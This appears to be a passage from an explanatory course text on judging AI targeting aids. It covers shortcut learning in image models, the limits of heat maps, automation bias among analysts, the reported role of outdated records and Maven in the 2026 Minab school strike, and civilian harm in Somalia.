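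A score is worth showing to the valley analyst if it is lower when the model is wrong, and an explanation is worth showing if the analyst can check it against the picture. For example, the analyst can look in the picture for "long parallel tubes on a truck bed" but can't use it to check whether the object is "consistent with known launcher deployments."

Confidence scores may also be useful in training. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged how likely it was that pictured white blood cells were cancerous. They practised with a model that was right about 94% of the time, then worked without it. During practice, one group saw the model's original scores, which were too cautious given its accuracy, a second saw corrected scores, and a third saw only the labels. Only the first group's own probabilities became better calibrated, because its members became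 less confident. They became no better than the others at telling the cells apart. Cautious scores might therefore teach trainees not to claim 99% certainty, but trainees will need another way to learn which trucks are hard to judge.

### Questions to put to a system

CSET's framework for military decision support, devised by Probasco and colleagues, turns much of this into a checklist. They wrote it for commanders who may not know how a system works internally, and grouped the risks under scope, data and how people and machines work together.

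On scope:

- What tasks did the makers test this system for, and is mine one of them?
- How does this place differ from the test sites? (The researchers' example is a model that learns to spot flooded buildings in Houston and then has to work in Russia or Germany.)
- Is the output about something that is there now, or a prediction of what people will do?
- Could better information settle the question, or does the answer depend on a choice that the enemy has not yet made?

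On data:

- Do the training data support this kind of conclusion, and how recent are they?
- How many real examples of the event existed to learn from? For uprisings, the answer is hundreds at most.
- Who is missing from the data because they hide well, and is one busy sensor drowning out the others?

On human judgment:

- What exactly does this number or sentence claim?
- What can I check without using the system?
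- Would I accept this so readily if it contradicted what I already believed?
- Is the pace of work leaving me time to say no?

The framework is a proposal, and its designers did not test whether people who use it make better decisions. An analyst can answer the human-judgment questions alone at the screen. The maker or whoever tested the system needs to answer most of the questions on scope and data, preferably on one page that the analyst reads before the shift. An analyst who has read that the system was not tested in snow, for example, knows to treat the first alert of winter with caution. If nobody can fill in the page, the unit should find that out before the system goes into use.

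## Mislearning: when a model has learned the wrong pattern

Developers can test a model carefully and still not notice mislearning, because the wrong pattern fits the training data. Suppose the makers of the valley detector photographed launchers on army training grounds, where heavy vehicles had churned up the earth, and photographed ordinary trucks on paved roads. A model that responds to tyre tracks will label nearly all of those pictures correctly. In the valley it will flag farm trucks in muddy yards and miss a launcher parked on concrete.

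*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) calls this kind of pattern a shortcut and uses a toy example to explain why ordinary tests miss it. The researchers trained a network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned to tell them apart by position instead of shape. It did well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than guessing once the researchers moved the shapes around.

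Developers usually split one collection of pictures at random into a training set and a test set, so any accidental pattern in the collection ends up in both. The test catches overfitting, in which a model more or less memorises its training pictures and fails on new ones of the same kind, but it does not catch a model that uses an accidental pattern as a shortcut.

A single wrong alert rarely tells the analyst whether the model has mislearned. The possible causes look different over many alerts:

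| Cause | Example in the valley | What the analyst would see over time |
|---|---|---|
| Mislearning | The model responds to tyre tracks | Errors concentrate where farm trucks leave tracks |
| Random error | Glare pushes one truck's score over the threshold | Errors have nothing in common |
| Bad input | The picture is blurred or out of date | The model is right when it gets a good picture |
| Badly set threshold | A threshold of 0.5 lets through many weak detections | A different threshold gives an acceptable balance of errors |
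| Deception | The enemy builds a dummy launcher out of pipe | Errors appear where they help the enemy |

These causes can combine, as when an enemy discovers that the detector relies on tracks and rakes them away. A new threshold won't fix a mislearned model, because a truck in deep mud may score higher than a real launcher on concrete.

### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

*Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) documents a case of mislearning. The researchers trained networks to find pneumonia in chest X-rays, using 158,323 images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share of images labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

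The researchers measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen image with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. One model learned from Mount Sinai and NIH images together.

| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH combined | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
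| Indiana, which the model had never seen | 0.815 |

It is odd for a model to do better on images from two hospitals combined than on images from either one, but here the hospital itself predicts the label. When the researchers ranked the combined images by hospital alone, they got an AUC of 0.861.

About 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the images without pneumonia came from NIH. If you draw one of each at random, 73% of the time the pneumonia image is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH, so ranking by hospital gets the pair right. In another 25% of draws, both images come from the same hospital, and a coin toss gets half of those right. In total, ranking by hospital gets about 86% of pairs right.

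Knowing the hospital helps predict the label, because a Mount Sinai image is more likely to be labeled as pneumonia. But a doctor at Mount Sinai needs to know which of the hospital's patients are ill, and knowing the hospital doesn't help with that. This is why the scores fall to 0.805 and 0.733 within each hospital.

A network that the researchers trained to identify where an X-ray came from was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. Technicians place a metal token in the corner of the image to mark left or right, and the tokens differ between hospitals. Covering the token would not have hidden where the image came from, because in a sample of NIH images, about 36 of the 49 regions into which the researchers divided each image were enough on their own to identify the source.

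To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the problem, Zech and colleagues built new training sets that differed only in those rates. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the AUC was 0.739 on the combined test images and 0.732 in Indiana. When they set the rate to 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the combined images and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. A developer who looked only at the results on the combined images would have thought the model had improved greatly.

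The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 images showed pneumonia. Models trained at a single hospital did not do significantly worse in Indiana than at the hospital where they were trained. But using images from one hospital does not remove the risk. At Mount Sinai, the wards and the emergency department used portable scanners from different makers, and the pneumonia rate was 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. A network distinguished the two departments' images without error. The researchers noticed the difference between the scanners only after looking through the images.

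### Tanks, radar and other routes to the wrong pattern

Instructors often illustrate shortcuts with a story about an army that trained a network to find camouflaged tanks and discovered that it had learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. This probably never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions of the story but finds no original source, and the versions often disagree about the decade, the country and even the cue the network learned. The story likely began with a remark by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. In an email reproduced in *machine learning and unintended consequences*, he recalls suggesting at a Los Angeles talk about half a century earlier that a tank-finding network had only learned to separate a bright picture from a dim one. He doesn't claim that anyone confirmed his suggestion.

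Courses can use a real military example. For more than 25 years, researchers have tested radar recognition on MSTAR, a public collection of images of ten military vehicles. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the middle of every image, including the vehicle, and trained a network on the strip of ground left around the edge. The network still identified the missing vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

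This result shows that the background contains the answer, but a network given the whole image might still use the vehicle. Shaya cites more direct evidence from Belloni and colleagues. When they removed the background from the images given to a network trained on full images, its accuracy fell from 98% to 33%.

Shaya also tested a newer collection with 40 types of civilian vehicle. A network trained on images from two simple landscapes was 96.8% accurate on other images from those landscapes, but 22.8% accurate on vehicles among factories, streets and woods. When Shaya trained and tested it on only a square around each vehicle, accuracy in the new places rose to 30.8%, so the background had caused some of the errors. Most of the loss remained. Ground left inside the square, which was 80 pixels wide when a typical vehicle measured about 45, may explain some of it, but a network can also fail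 in a new place for other reasons.

A model can also learn the wrong pattern from its labels. Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, quote an example from the computer scientist Jenna Wiens. If doctors underdiagnose heart failure in women, a model trained on their records could learn that being female means a lower risk. Labels can also mean different things in different places. The program that labelled the Mount Sinai X-rays counted pneumonia as present when a radiologist had mentioned it as a possibility, a looser rule than the other two sources used.

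Bad labels are especially hard to detect because the test set usually contains them too. If the people who marked the valley pictures mistook pipe trucks for launchers, a detector that makes the same mistake will get a good score. Somebody has to check a sample of the labels against what was on the ground.

Gaps in the training data cause another kind of error. Shaya trained networks on radar images taken from some downward angles and tested them on others, keeping the number of training images fixed. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Spreading the training images over more angles did not help.

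The network did worse on vehicles missing from its training images at the test angle when those images showed most of the other vehicles from that angle. At a 45-degree gap, it recognised the missing vehicles 9.0% of the time, compared with 22.4% when it had no images of any vehicle from the test angle. With the partial gap, it usually mislabelled them as a vehicle it had been trained on from that angle. A launcher that has just entered service and that nobody has photographed from above might get a familiar, harmless label in the same way.

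Finally, the world can change after training. Probasco and colleagues cite models that predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains and began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. They warn that operators can't always see this kind of decline. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model for predicting deaths in intensive care, in which a priest's visit was a strong predictor. If a hospital changed its arrangements for such visits, the predictions would change even though the patients were no sicker.

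A distribution shift can also cause errors in a model that learned no shortcut. A valley detector that had correctly learned to recognize launch tubes would fail if the enemy began covering them with canvas.

### What an analyst can check

Suppose the valley analyst suspects that the detector relies on tyre tracks. The easiest check is to compare its errors by place, season and sensor. The analyst takes the month's 150 alerts, of which 60 were false, and sorts them by the state of the ground. These figures are invented:

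| | Dry yards | Muddy yards |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 90 | 60 |
| False alarms | 18 | 42 |
| Share of alerts that were false | 20% | 70% |
| Farm trucks photographed | 1,800 | 420 |
| Share of farm trucks flagged | 1% | 10% |

The most important result is in the last row: the model flags a farm truck ten times as often in mud. A lower base rate of launchers can't explain this. If launchers avoided muddy yards, a larger share of the alerts there would be false, but the model wouldn't flag a farm truck more often.

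The comparison shows where the model fails but not why. Mud may not be the cause, since the rain that makes it also brings dull light and wet camera lenses. An analyst who sorts the same alerts in twenty ways will probably find one difference by chance, so it is worth checking whether the pattern holds the following month. The analyst also needs to search some unflagged pictures from each kind of yard for missed launchers.

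Some shortcuts also work everywhere, so comparing results from different places will not expose them. Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a chest drain. A model may learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. It would do well at every hospital on patients who are already being treated, but miss those who still need treatment.

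To find the cause, the analyst can change a feature that should not matter and see whether the output moves. This usually requires a technician with a copy of the model. They take pictures of farm trucks that the model did not flag, add tyre tracks, and run the pictures again. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, turned this test into a score:

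spurious score = pictures that switch to "launcher" when the cue is added ÷ all pictures tested that lacked the cue and did not get that label

If the model relabels 90 of 100 trucks as launchers when the technician adds tracks, the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues counted a model as reliant on a cue if its score was above 0.85 and as normal if it was below 0.1. The technician should also erase the tracks around real launchers, since a model that relies on tracks should then miss some of those launchers.

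This is the strongest of the checks because it tests cause and effect directly, but it only covers cues that somebody has thought of. The editing itself can also affect the model's output. As a control, the technician makes an edit of the same size that adds something irrelevant, such as a patch of grass, and checks that the output does not change.

Someone should also confirm that an erased feature is gone. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) describes tests of models that answer questions about scans. In one round, two trainee physicians looked at a sample of the edited images, and the researchers rescored the models using only the erasures where neither trainee still saw a lesion. A model that still reports a lesion in such an image must be basing its answer on something else.

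If the unit can't get a copy of the model, the analyst can look for natural changes in existing images. For example, the drone may have photographed the same parked truck before and after a rainstorm. A few such pairs are weaker evidence than a hundred edited pictures, because the light will have changed too, but they require no extra resources to produce.

An analyst can check a single alert against a source the model did not use. Radio intercepts or last week's photograph, for example, can show that the object is only a truck. A second detector trained on the same pictures adds little, because it may have learned the same shortcut. The site record also adds little if it lists the farm as a launcher site only because of an earlier alert. An independent source that disagrees shows that the alert is wrong but not why, so the analyst needs to record the disagreement.

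For each rejected alert, the analyst uses an override log to record the picture, the score, the model version, the sensor, the ground conditions and the reason for rejecting it. The analyst later adds what the vehicle turned out to be, if anyone finds out. Somebody then reads the reasons together to look for patterns. If thirty entries mention mud, for example, that is a good lead for the editing test. However, the log contains only the errors that analysts caught, and a cluster of similar reasons may reflect a mistaken belief that the analysts share.

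Finally, the unit should test the model again after every update, using a fixed set of pictures with known answers that includes trucks in mud and launchers on concrete. Overall accuracy is not enough to judge an update by. Shaya compared an ordinary network with SARATR-X, a newer one that its makers had pretrained on about 180,000 radar images. Both were 99.1% accurate on full MSTAR images. With the vehicle blanked out, the newer network was 79.2% accurate and the ordinary one 73.3%. This shows that the newer network can extract more information from the background, but Shaya did not measure how much it uses the background when the vehicle is visible. The result is still a good reason for a unit to run its own background test before accepting an upgrade, even if overall accuracy is unchanged.

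A fixed test set only covers problems that someone already knows about, and it becomes outdated as the valley changes. The unit also has to keep the test pictures from the developer, because once they enter the training data, a good score on them is weak evidence of how the model will do on new ones.

### Whether heat maps expose shortcuts

Many systems offer a heat map, which colours the parts of a picture that some calculation identifies as contributing most to the output. If the valley detector's map highlighted the ground around the truck, the analyst could apparently spot the problem at a glance, without a log or a technician.

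Some evidence suggests that explanations can help people notice when a model has learned the wrong pattern. In a 2016 experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad model that separated wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* quotes their finding that almost all participants identified the snow after seeing explanations, and that their trust in the model fell substantially. Researchers have also used heat maps and other methods to find shortcuts in models that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays.

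Snow behind a wolf is an easy cue to name, and later studies made the task harder. Adebayo and colleagues planted shortcuts in models that classified dog breeds and asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, whether they would recommend each one for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). These are the median ratings for the faulty model:

| Shown with the model's predictions | Not told about possible shortcuts | Told about them |
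|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 3 | 3 |
| Training pictures that most influenced the output | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made participants more doubtful, but mostly moved them from approval to indecision. Participants rejected the faulty model only when they knew what kind of shortcut to look for and had a method that scored named concepts, including the planted shortcut. In separate tests on medical images, heat maps were poor at showing that a model relied on a blurred background. They also highlighted a hospital tag for models that did not rely on it, which could lead an analyst to report a nonexistent fault.

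Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) suggest why in *Feature salience*. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same picture collection. A faint watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first version, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third. They found that the network trained on the first version relied on the watermark, because its AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the mark was equally common on both animals.

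The team then applied five heat-map methods to all the networks. The maps highlighted the watermark whether or not it had been useful in training, and even when the network's training images had contained no watermarks. The presence of the mark in a picture explained over 45% of the variation in how strongly the maps highlighted that area, while its usefulness in training explained at most 3%. The maps looked much like the output of a simple edge-finding filter, which uses no trained model.

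This casts doubt on some famous successes. One of the methods had highlighted a photographer's watermark on pictures of horses, and researchers took this as proof that the method could uncover shortcuts. Clark and colleagues used the same settings and got the same kind of result from networks with no such shortcut. The horse model may well have relied on the watermark, but the map was not good evidence that it did.

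A heat map also can't highlight something that is absent. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a model that learned to recognise sheep by an artificial patch added to the training pictures. When a sheep appeared without the patch, the model often called it a cow. Because the patch was missing from that picture, the researchers had to go back to the training data to find the cause. The valley analyst would have the same problem if the detector missed a launcher because the launcher had left no tracks. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) notes that networks can also exploit image details that are present but not obvious to people, and that diagnostic models have used traces of the scanner's manufacturer.

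Even an accurate heat map may not change what people do. Malcom and Smith report a trial in which 457 clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. Unaided, they were right about 73% of the time. The researchers gave them some advice from deliberately biased models, such as one that predicted pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over, and this cut their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps that highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density, but the maps did not help them recover the lost accuracy.

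A misleading heat map can be worse than none. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports experiments in which people who saw uninformative explanations were worse at predicting a model's decisions than people who saw no explanation. A heat map is best used as a source of guesses to test. If it highlights the mud, a technician should edit the mud out of the image and see whether the alert goes away.

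### When one analyst sees too little

It is largely unreasonable to expect analysts working alone to notice mislearning through any of these checks, because they judge one alert at a time and mislearning is a pattern across many. Suppose 40% of alerts are normally false, and an analyst gets four alerts from snowy fields in a month, three of them false. Even if snow made no difference, at least three of four alerts would be false about 18% of the time, so the analyst has no good reason to suspect the snow.

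Suppose ten analysts have the same experience and someone adds up their logs. Thirty false alarms out of 40 would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 months. The count can show this even if none of the analysts noticed anything unusual, as long as they all recorded the ground conditions in the same way and someone had the job of counting.

Software can help with the counting. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes SpRAy, a method that groups heat maps from many pictures to reveal distinct strategies a model uses. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) summarises maps by the kind of object they highlight, and reports shortcuts that appeared in only a small fraction of pictures. Pooled maps may still highlight whatever is most conspicuous, as Clark and colleagues found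 for single maps, so any pattern they show needs the editing test too.

A more serious weakness of pooling is that it assumes analysts still judge independently of the model. Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, tested how working with a model that repeatedly makes the same mistake affects people. They taught 86 medical students to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue by judging which of two cell colours was more common. Everyone practised this rule first.

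Half of the students then classified 60 samples with advice from a simulated AI. The AI was right on 50 and wrong on the other ten, which all had the same 40:60 mix of colours. The other half worked without advice. Afterwards both groups classified 25 new samples with no AI. Nobody received feedback on their answers.

| | Students who had AI advice | Students who never had it |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on the 40:60 samples, first stage | 35% | 1% |
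| Errors on the 40:60 samples, after the AI was gone | 26% | 1% |
| Evenly mixed samples given the label the AI had wrongly used | 76% | 39% |

The students knew the correct rule, and the control group, which received no advice, applied it easily. But many of those who had worked with the AI repeated its error after it was removed, and extended the error to evenly mixed samples that the AI had never labelled. On all other samples they did very slightly better than the control group. The students who made the most errors on the 40:60 samples tended to rate the AI as more helpful.

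The result agrees with an earlier experiment by Vicente and Matute, run with members of the public in 2023. The drift towards dengue in the study by von Felten and colleagues may be a similar effect. But the students' task was artificial, and the unassisted stage came directly after the assisted one, so nobody knows how long the habit lasts. Feedback might also have prevented the habit, though an analyst who rarely finds out what a vehicle turned out to be is in much the same position as the students.

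If the valley analysts pick up the detector's error, they too will start to see launchers in muddy yards. They will gradually stop rejecting alerts like the 42 in the log, and the model will seem to have improved. If the makers then train the model further on confirmed alerts, the analysts' mistakes will become labels and strengthen the shortcut.

A unit can partly protect itself by having people who have never worked with the detector judge a sample of pictures each month without seeing its alerts. If they identify a truck where the regular analysts confirmed a launcher, the regular analysts may have adopted the model's error, and someone should find out what the vehicle was. The unit could also test for this by planting known mistakes in the system's output. Vicente and colleagues did not try either remedy, and finding outside readers who are good at reading pictures of farms may be the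 hardest part.

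## Failures outside the model: old records, lost warnings and haste

A model can work as intended and still help to kill the wrong people. Suppose the valley detector correctly finds a truck beside a shed, and the site record lists the shed as an ammunition store. The army wrote that entry eight years ago, and a family has since moved in. The analyst may know the detector's threshold, its false-alarm rate and its errors with tyre tracks, but none of that is a reason to doubt the entry for the shed.

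The analyst needs to know how recent the record is (its currency) and where it came from (its provenance). Currency is easy to misjudge because one entry can have three dates: when a drone took the picture, when somebody last decided what the building was, and when somebody last approved the entry. If an officer renews the entry every spring without looking at a new picture, it will seem a few months old although the evidence is eight years old. Provenance matters because copied entries can look like independent agreement. Three databases that list the shed as an ammunition store amount to one piece of evidence if two of them copied the third.

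Both are hard to track in Maven Smart System. CSIS reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed its version from 179 data sources in 2024, and that the number has grown significantly since. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) adds that language models scan and summarise documents for Maven. The system's map outlines schools, hospitals and other protected sites in blue. If nobody has recorded a building as a school, it will presumably have no blue outline, however well the software works.

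### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. It was a Saturday, a school day in Iran, and staff were calling parents to collect their children. Airwars (2026), a London group that records civilian casualties, has named 157 dead, 123 of them children aged 13 or under.

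Other counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. The Minab prosecutor announced 156 in April, down from an earlier figure of 168. A UN mission reported 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* gives Airwars's full range as 157 to 168. CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* quoted Iranian state media saying that 168 children and 14 teachers had died, which would make 182, but AP treats 168 as the total. The lower figures are the best supported because Airwars and the prosecutor both based their counts on identified individuals.

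The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises reporting by Bloomberg, notes that Admiral Cooper testified only that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. President Trump has said, "I don't think it was us." But CNN's Zachary Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cites sources who say that within a week the military's own damage assessments pointed to a US strike.

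The school was in the same walled compound as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, in a building that had once belonged to the base. The building became a school, with its own fence, more than a decade ago. A Washington Post analysis of satellite images, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), dates the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016 and finds a play area on Google Earth as early as 2017. US records still listed a naval facility there.

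An analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a Los Angeles Times report, but the digital tool the analyst used had no link to the official target database. Reviewers looked at the building several times, but nobody corrected the database, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input. Its replacement is years late. A US official similarly told AP that one analyst had identified the school as early as seven years before, and that the people who develop targets never learned of it.

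The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used was seven years old. But a picture from about 2019 should have shown the entrances and the play area. If these reports are right, the imagery was recent enough to reveal the error, but the decision about the building's use was outdated.

Commanders reportedly bypassed a second, broader warning. Cohen's sources said critical databases carried warnings that the intelligence on possible Iranian targets was severely out of date, and that senior commanders went ahead for "expediency" in a rush to supply targets. The warnings were part of the target-development software, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Linking the databases might have brought the 2019 note to the people choosing targets, but it would not have helped with warnings they had already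 seen.

The list of targets to review was long. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that more than 1,000 targets were struck in the first 24 hours. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* relays a Washington Post report that planners had added hundreds of locations to the lists of potential targets in the preceding weeks. It is unclear whether the school was one of those locations.

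Several other people handle a target before a strike. Defense One (2026) lists a "weaponeer", who matches the target to the available munitions, and a lawyer, who informs the commander of the consequences. Both work from the target's entry, so neither is likely to discover that it is false. Target vetting, an optional step, is meant to catch such errors by checking the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it remains unclear whether Central Command started it for these targets.

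Outsiders can check the deaths, the satellite pictures and the building's history. But the accounts of the lost note, the age of the imagery and the bypassed alerts come from officials and other sources, mostly unnamed, who spoke to reporters.

### What part AI played

Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame people. They think the compound was probably on a target list the United States had compiled over decades, and that human reviewers would have looked at it again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. They add that the military uses AI mostly to identify unknown or moving targets, not fixed ones already on file. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because an internet search could have revealed the school and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. This account appeared less than three weeks after the strike, and much of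 it describes how such targets normally reach the list, so it is weaker evidence of what happened in this case.

Bloomberg published a different account in September, citing officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. According to a newsletter article, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), the officials said that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI all contributed. The article's headline goes well beyond that list. EconoTimes reports that, according to Bloomberg, Maven recommended the site as a target. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He may well be right, but a person who approves a recommendation without checking it has also made the final decision, so his account doesn't rule out over-reliance.

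The two accounts are compatible. Maven could have recommended a site that people had wrongly listed years earlier. In that case the error came from people, but the software may have made the old listing look like fresh analysis, which invites automation bias. It is still unknown whether reviewers would have checked the site more carefully without the recommendation. Reports also conflict over Claude, the Anthropic language model used with Maven. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times (2026) reported that it does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest.

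Law professor Rebecca Crootof argues in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026) that the institution is at fault whether or not it used AI. In her view, bad data probably led to the strike, and AI speeds up and multiplies the results of bad data. She notes that the Pentagon hired about 166 people under a 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm, then scrapped the effort. The plan included real-time mapping of where civilians were, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Central Command's own civilian-harm team shrank from ten people to one.

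The staff cuts cannot have created the error, though, because the analyst's note was lost in 2019, before the programme existed. Wes Bryant, who worked in the Pentagon's civilian-protection office from 2024, told AP that the cuts stopped work on updating the lists of protected sites, but that the lists were already known to be out of date. The cuts may have removed people who would have caught the mistake.

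Crootof's explanation fits the public evidence best because it covers both the lost note and the later haste. It also prevents officers from using the software as an excuse. But "the process" is too broad a diagnosis to build a course on. An instructor needs to know which step failed, who was responsible for it and what that person could see at the time.

The Pentagon's inquiry might answer those questions, but it was still unpublished in late October. Cohen reports that the investigating officer submitted findings to Central Command in April. By early July, the Pentagon had not asked the Defense Intelligence Agency for the usual final stage of damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. One US official said the inquiry was meant to replace that stage, and that the delay reflected failures going back years. Other sources said Central Command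 had "locked down" what it learned from interviews, even though commanders still choosing targets could have used it. If so, analysts in the same war could not learn from it either.

### What Central Command changed

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts determine whether a building is military or civilian. Analysts also get more open-source information about civilian activity nearby, and the military has tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

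These changes address the right problem, but Maven still can't correct the authoritative database. An analyst who follows up a flag and finds a school must get the correction into a different system, the step at which the 2019 warning failed. Extra flags are also little use if commanders can bypass them, as they reportedly did in February. Public accounts of the changes do not mention whether a commander can still approve a strike while a flag is unresolved.

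### Four checks, and the time to make them

A course could turn the case into four questions for an analyst to ask about any site:

1. How old is the evidence? Look for the date of the picture and the date when somebody last decided what the site was. A recent approval date proves little.
2. What confirms it independently? Use something that does not come from the same record, such as a public map, a business listing or a new picture.
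3. Where must I enter a warning so that the people choosing targets will see it? Ask one of them to confirm that it has arrived.
4. Who can stop the process, and how do I reach that person now?

Asking the second question would have been the most likely way to expose the error at Minab in the last two days before the strike. Asking the first would have revealed old intelligence, but so much of the material was old that the school would not have stood out. Asking the third in 2019 could have prevented the strike years later, provided that the analyst had a working route to the target database. Asking the fourth does not uncover errors, but without it an analyst who discovers a school the night before an attack may be unable to do anything about it.

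Defense One argues the strike indicates that Maven lets targeting move faster than people can validate the steps. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control. This is a serious difficulty when the target is moving. A launcher may leave the valley in minutes, so the unit has to check the surrounding buildings beforehand.

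The Minab compound was a fixed site, so analysts could have checked it in advance. Suppose a search of public maps and websites takes ten minutes per site. A thousand sites would take about 167 hours, or a little over eight hours each for 20 people. The real figure would be higher, because the target lists included more sites than were struck on the first day, a compound has many buildings, and the useful sources are often in Persian. Even if the work took five times as long, 20 people could finish it in about a working week, and officials had been developing possible Iranian targets for years.

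Using outdated intelligence matters legally as well as practically, because the laws of war require attackers to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the reported use of such intelligence as a failure to take those precautions.

The check requires people who can do it. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 the jobs were hard to fill. He also said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

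Better analyst training alone would not have been enough. The analyst in 2019 apparently saw what the building had become, and training others to be as observant would have produced more notes in the same unconnected tool. In July, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) asked the defense secretary what formal procedures exist for analysts to report concerns about a target and for anyone to review the target afterwards. Instructors need those answers before they teach the third question.

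The fourth question also depends on rules that an analyst can't write. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) argues that the Pentagon should have to pause, commission an independent audit and give a public account after grave civilian harm, and that no rule currently requires this. Such a rule would help after the first disaster, but to prevent that disaster, the analyst would need a way to hold a single target until somebody resolves the doubt about it.

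### Maven in Somalia

Minab is a single case, so it can't show whether AI-supported targeting harms more civilians overall. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, an analysis for The Intercept and Airwars, looks for an answer in Somalia. The journalist Katrina Manson had reported that US forces introduced Maven's computer vision there in December 2017. Shabibi compared Airwars's records of alleged US strikes in the two years before that date with those in the two years after it. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the main results, from which the deaths per strike follow:

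| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

The minimum number of deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 came from the higher number of deaths per strike. The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could be due to chance. If the true risk had stayed the same, a difference of about that size would appear roughly one time in four.

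Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump loosened the rules for strikes in part of Somalia by designating it an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously had to meet a standard of near certainty. The looser rules could have led to more strikes, and riskier ones, without any AI. Airwars may also have become more or less likely to learn of civilian deaths as reporting from Somalia changed.

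Maven may still have contributed to the extra strikes. A system that finds more possible targets may lead commanders to strike more often, and deaths per strike would not capture that effect. The Intercept article acknowledges that other factors contributed and calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role from a large enough set of cases, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. According to Airwars, the first public statement linking Maven to particular strikes came only in February 2024.
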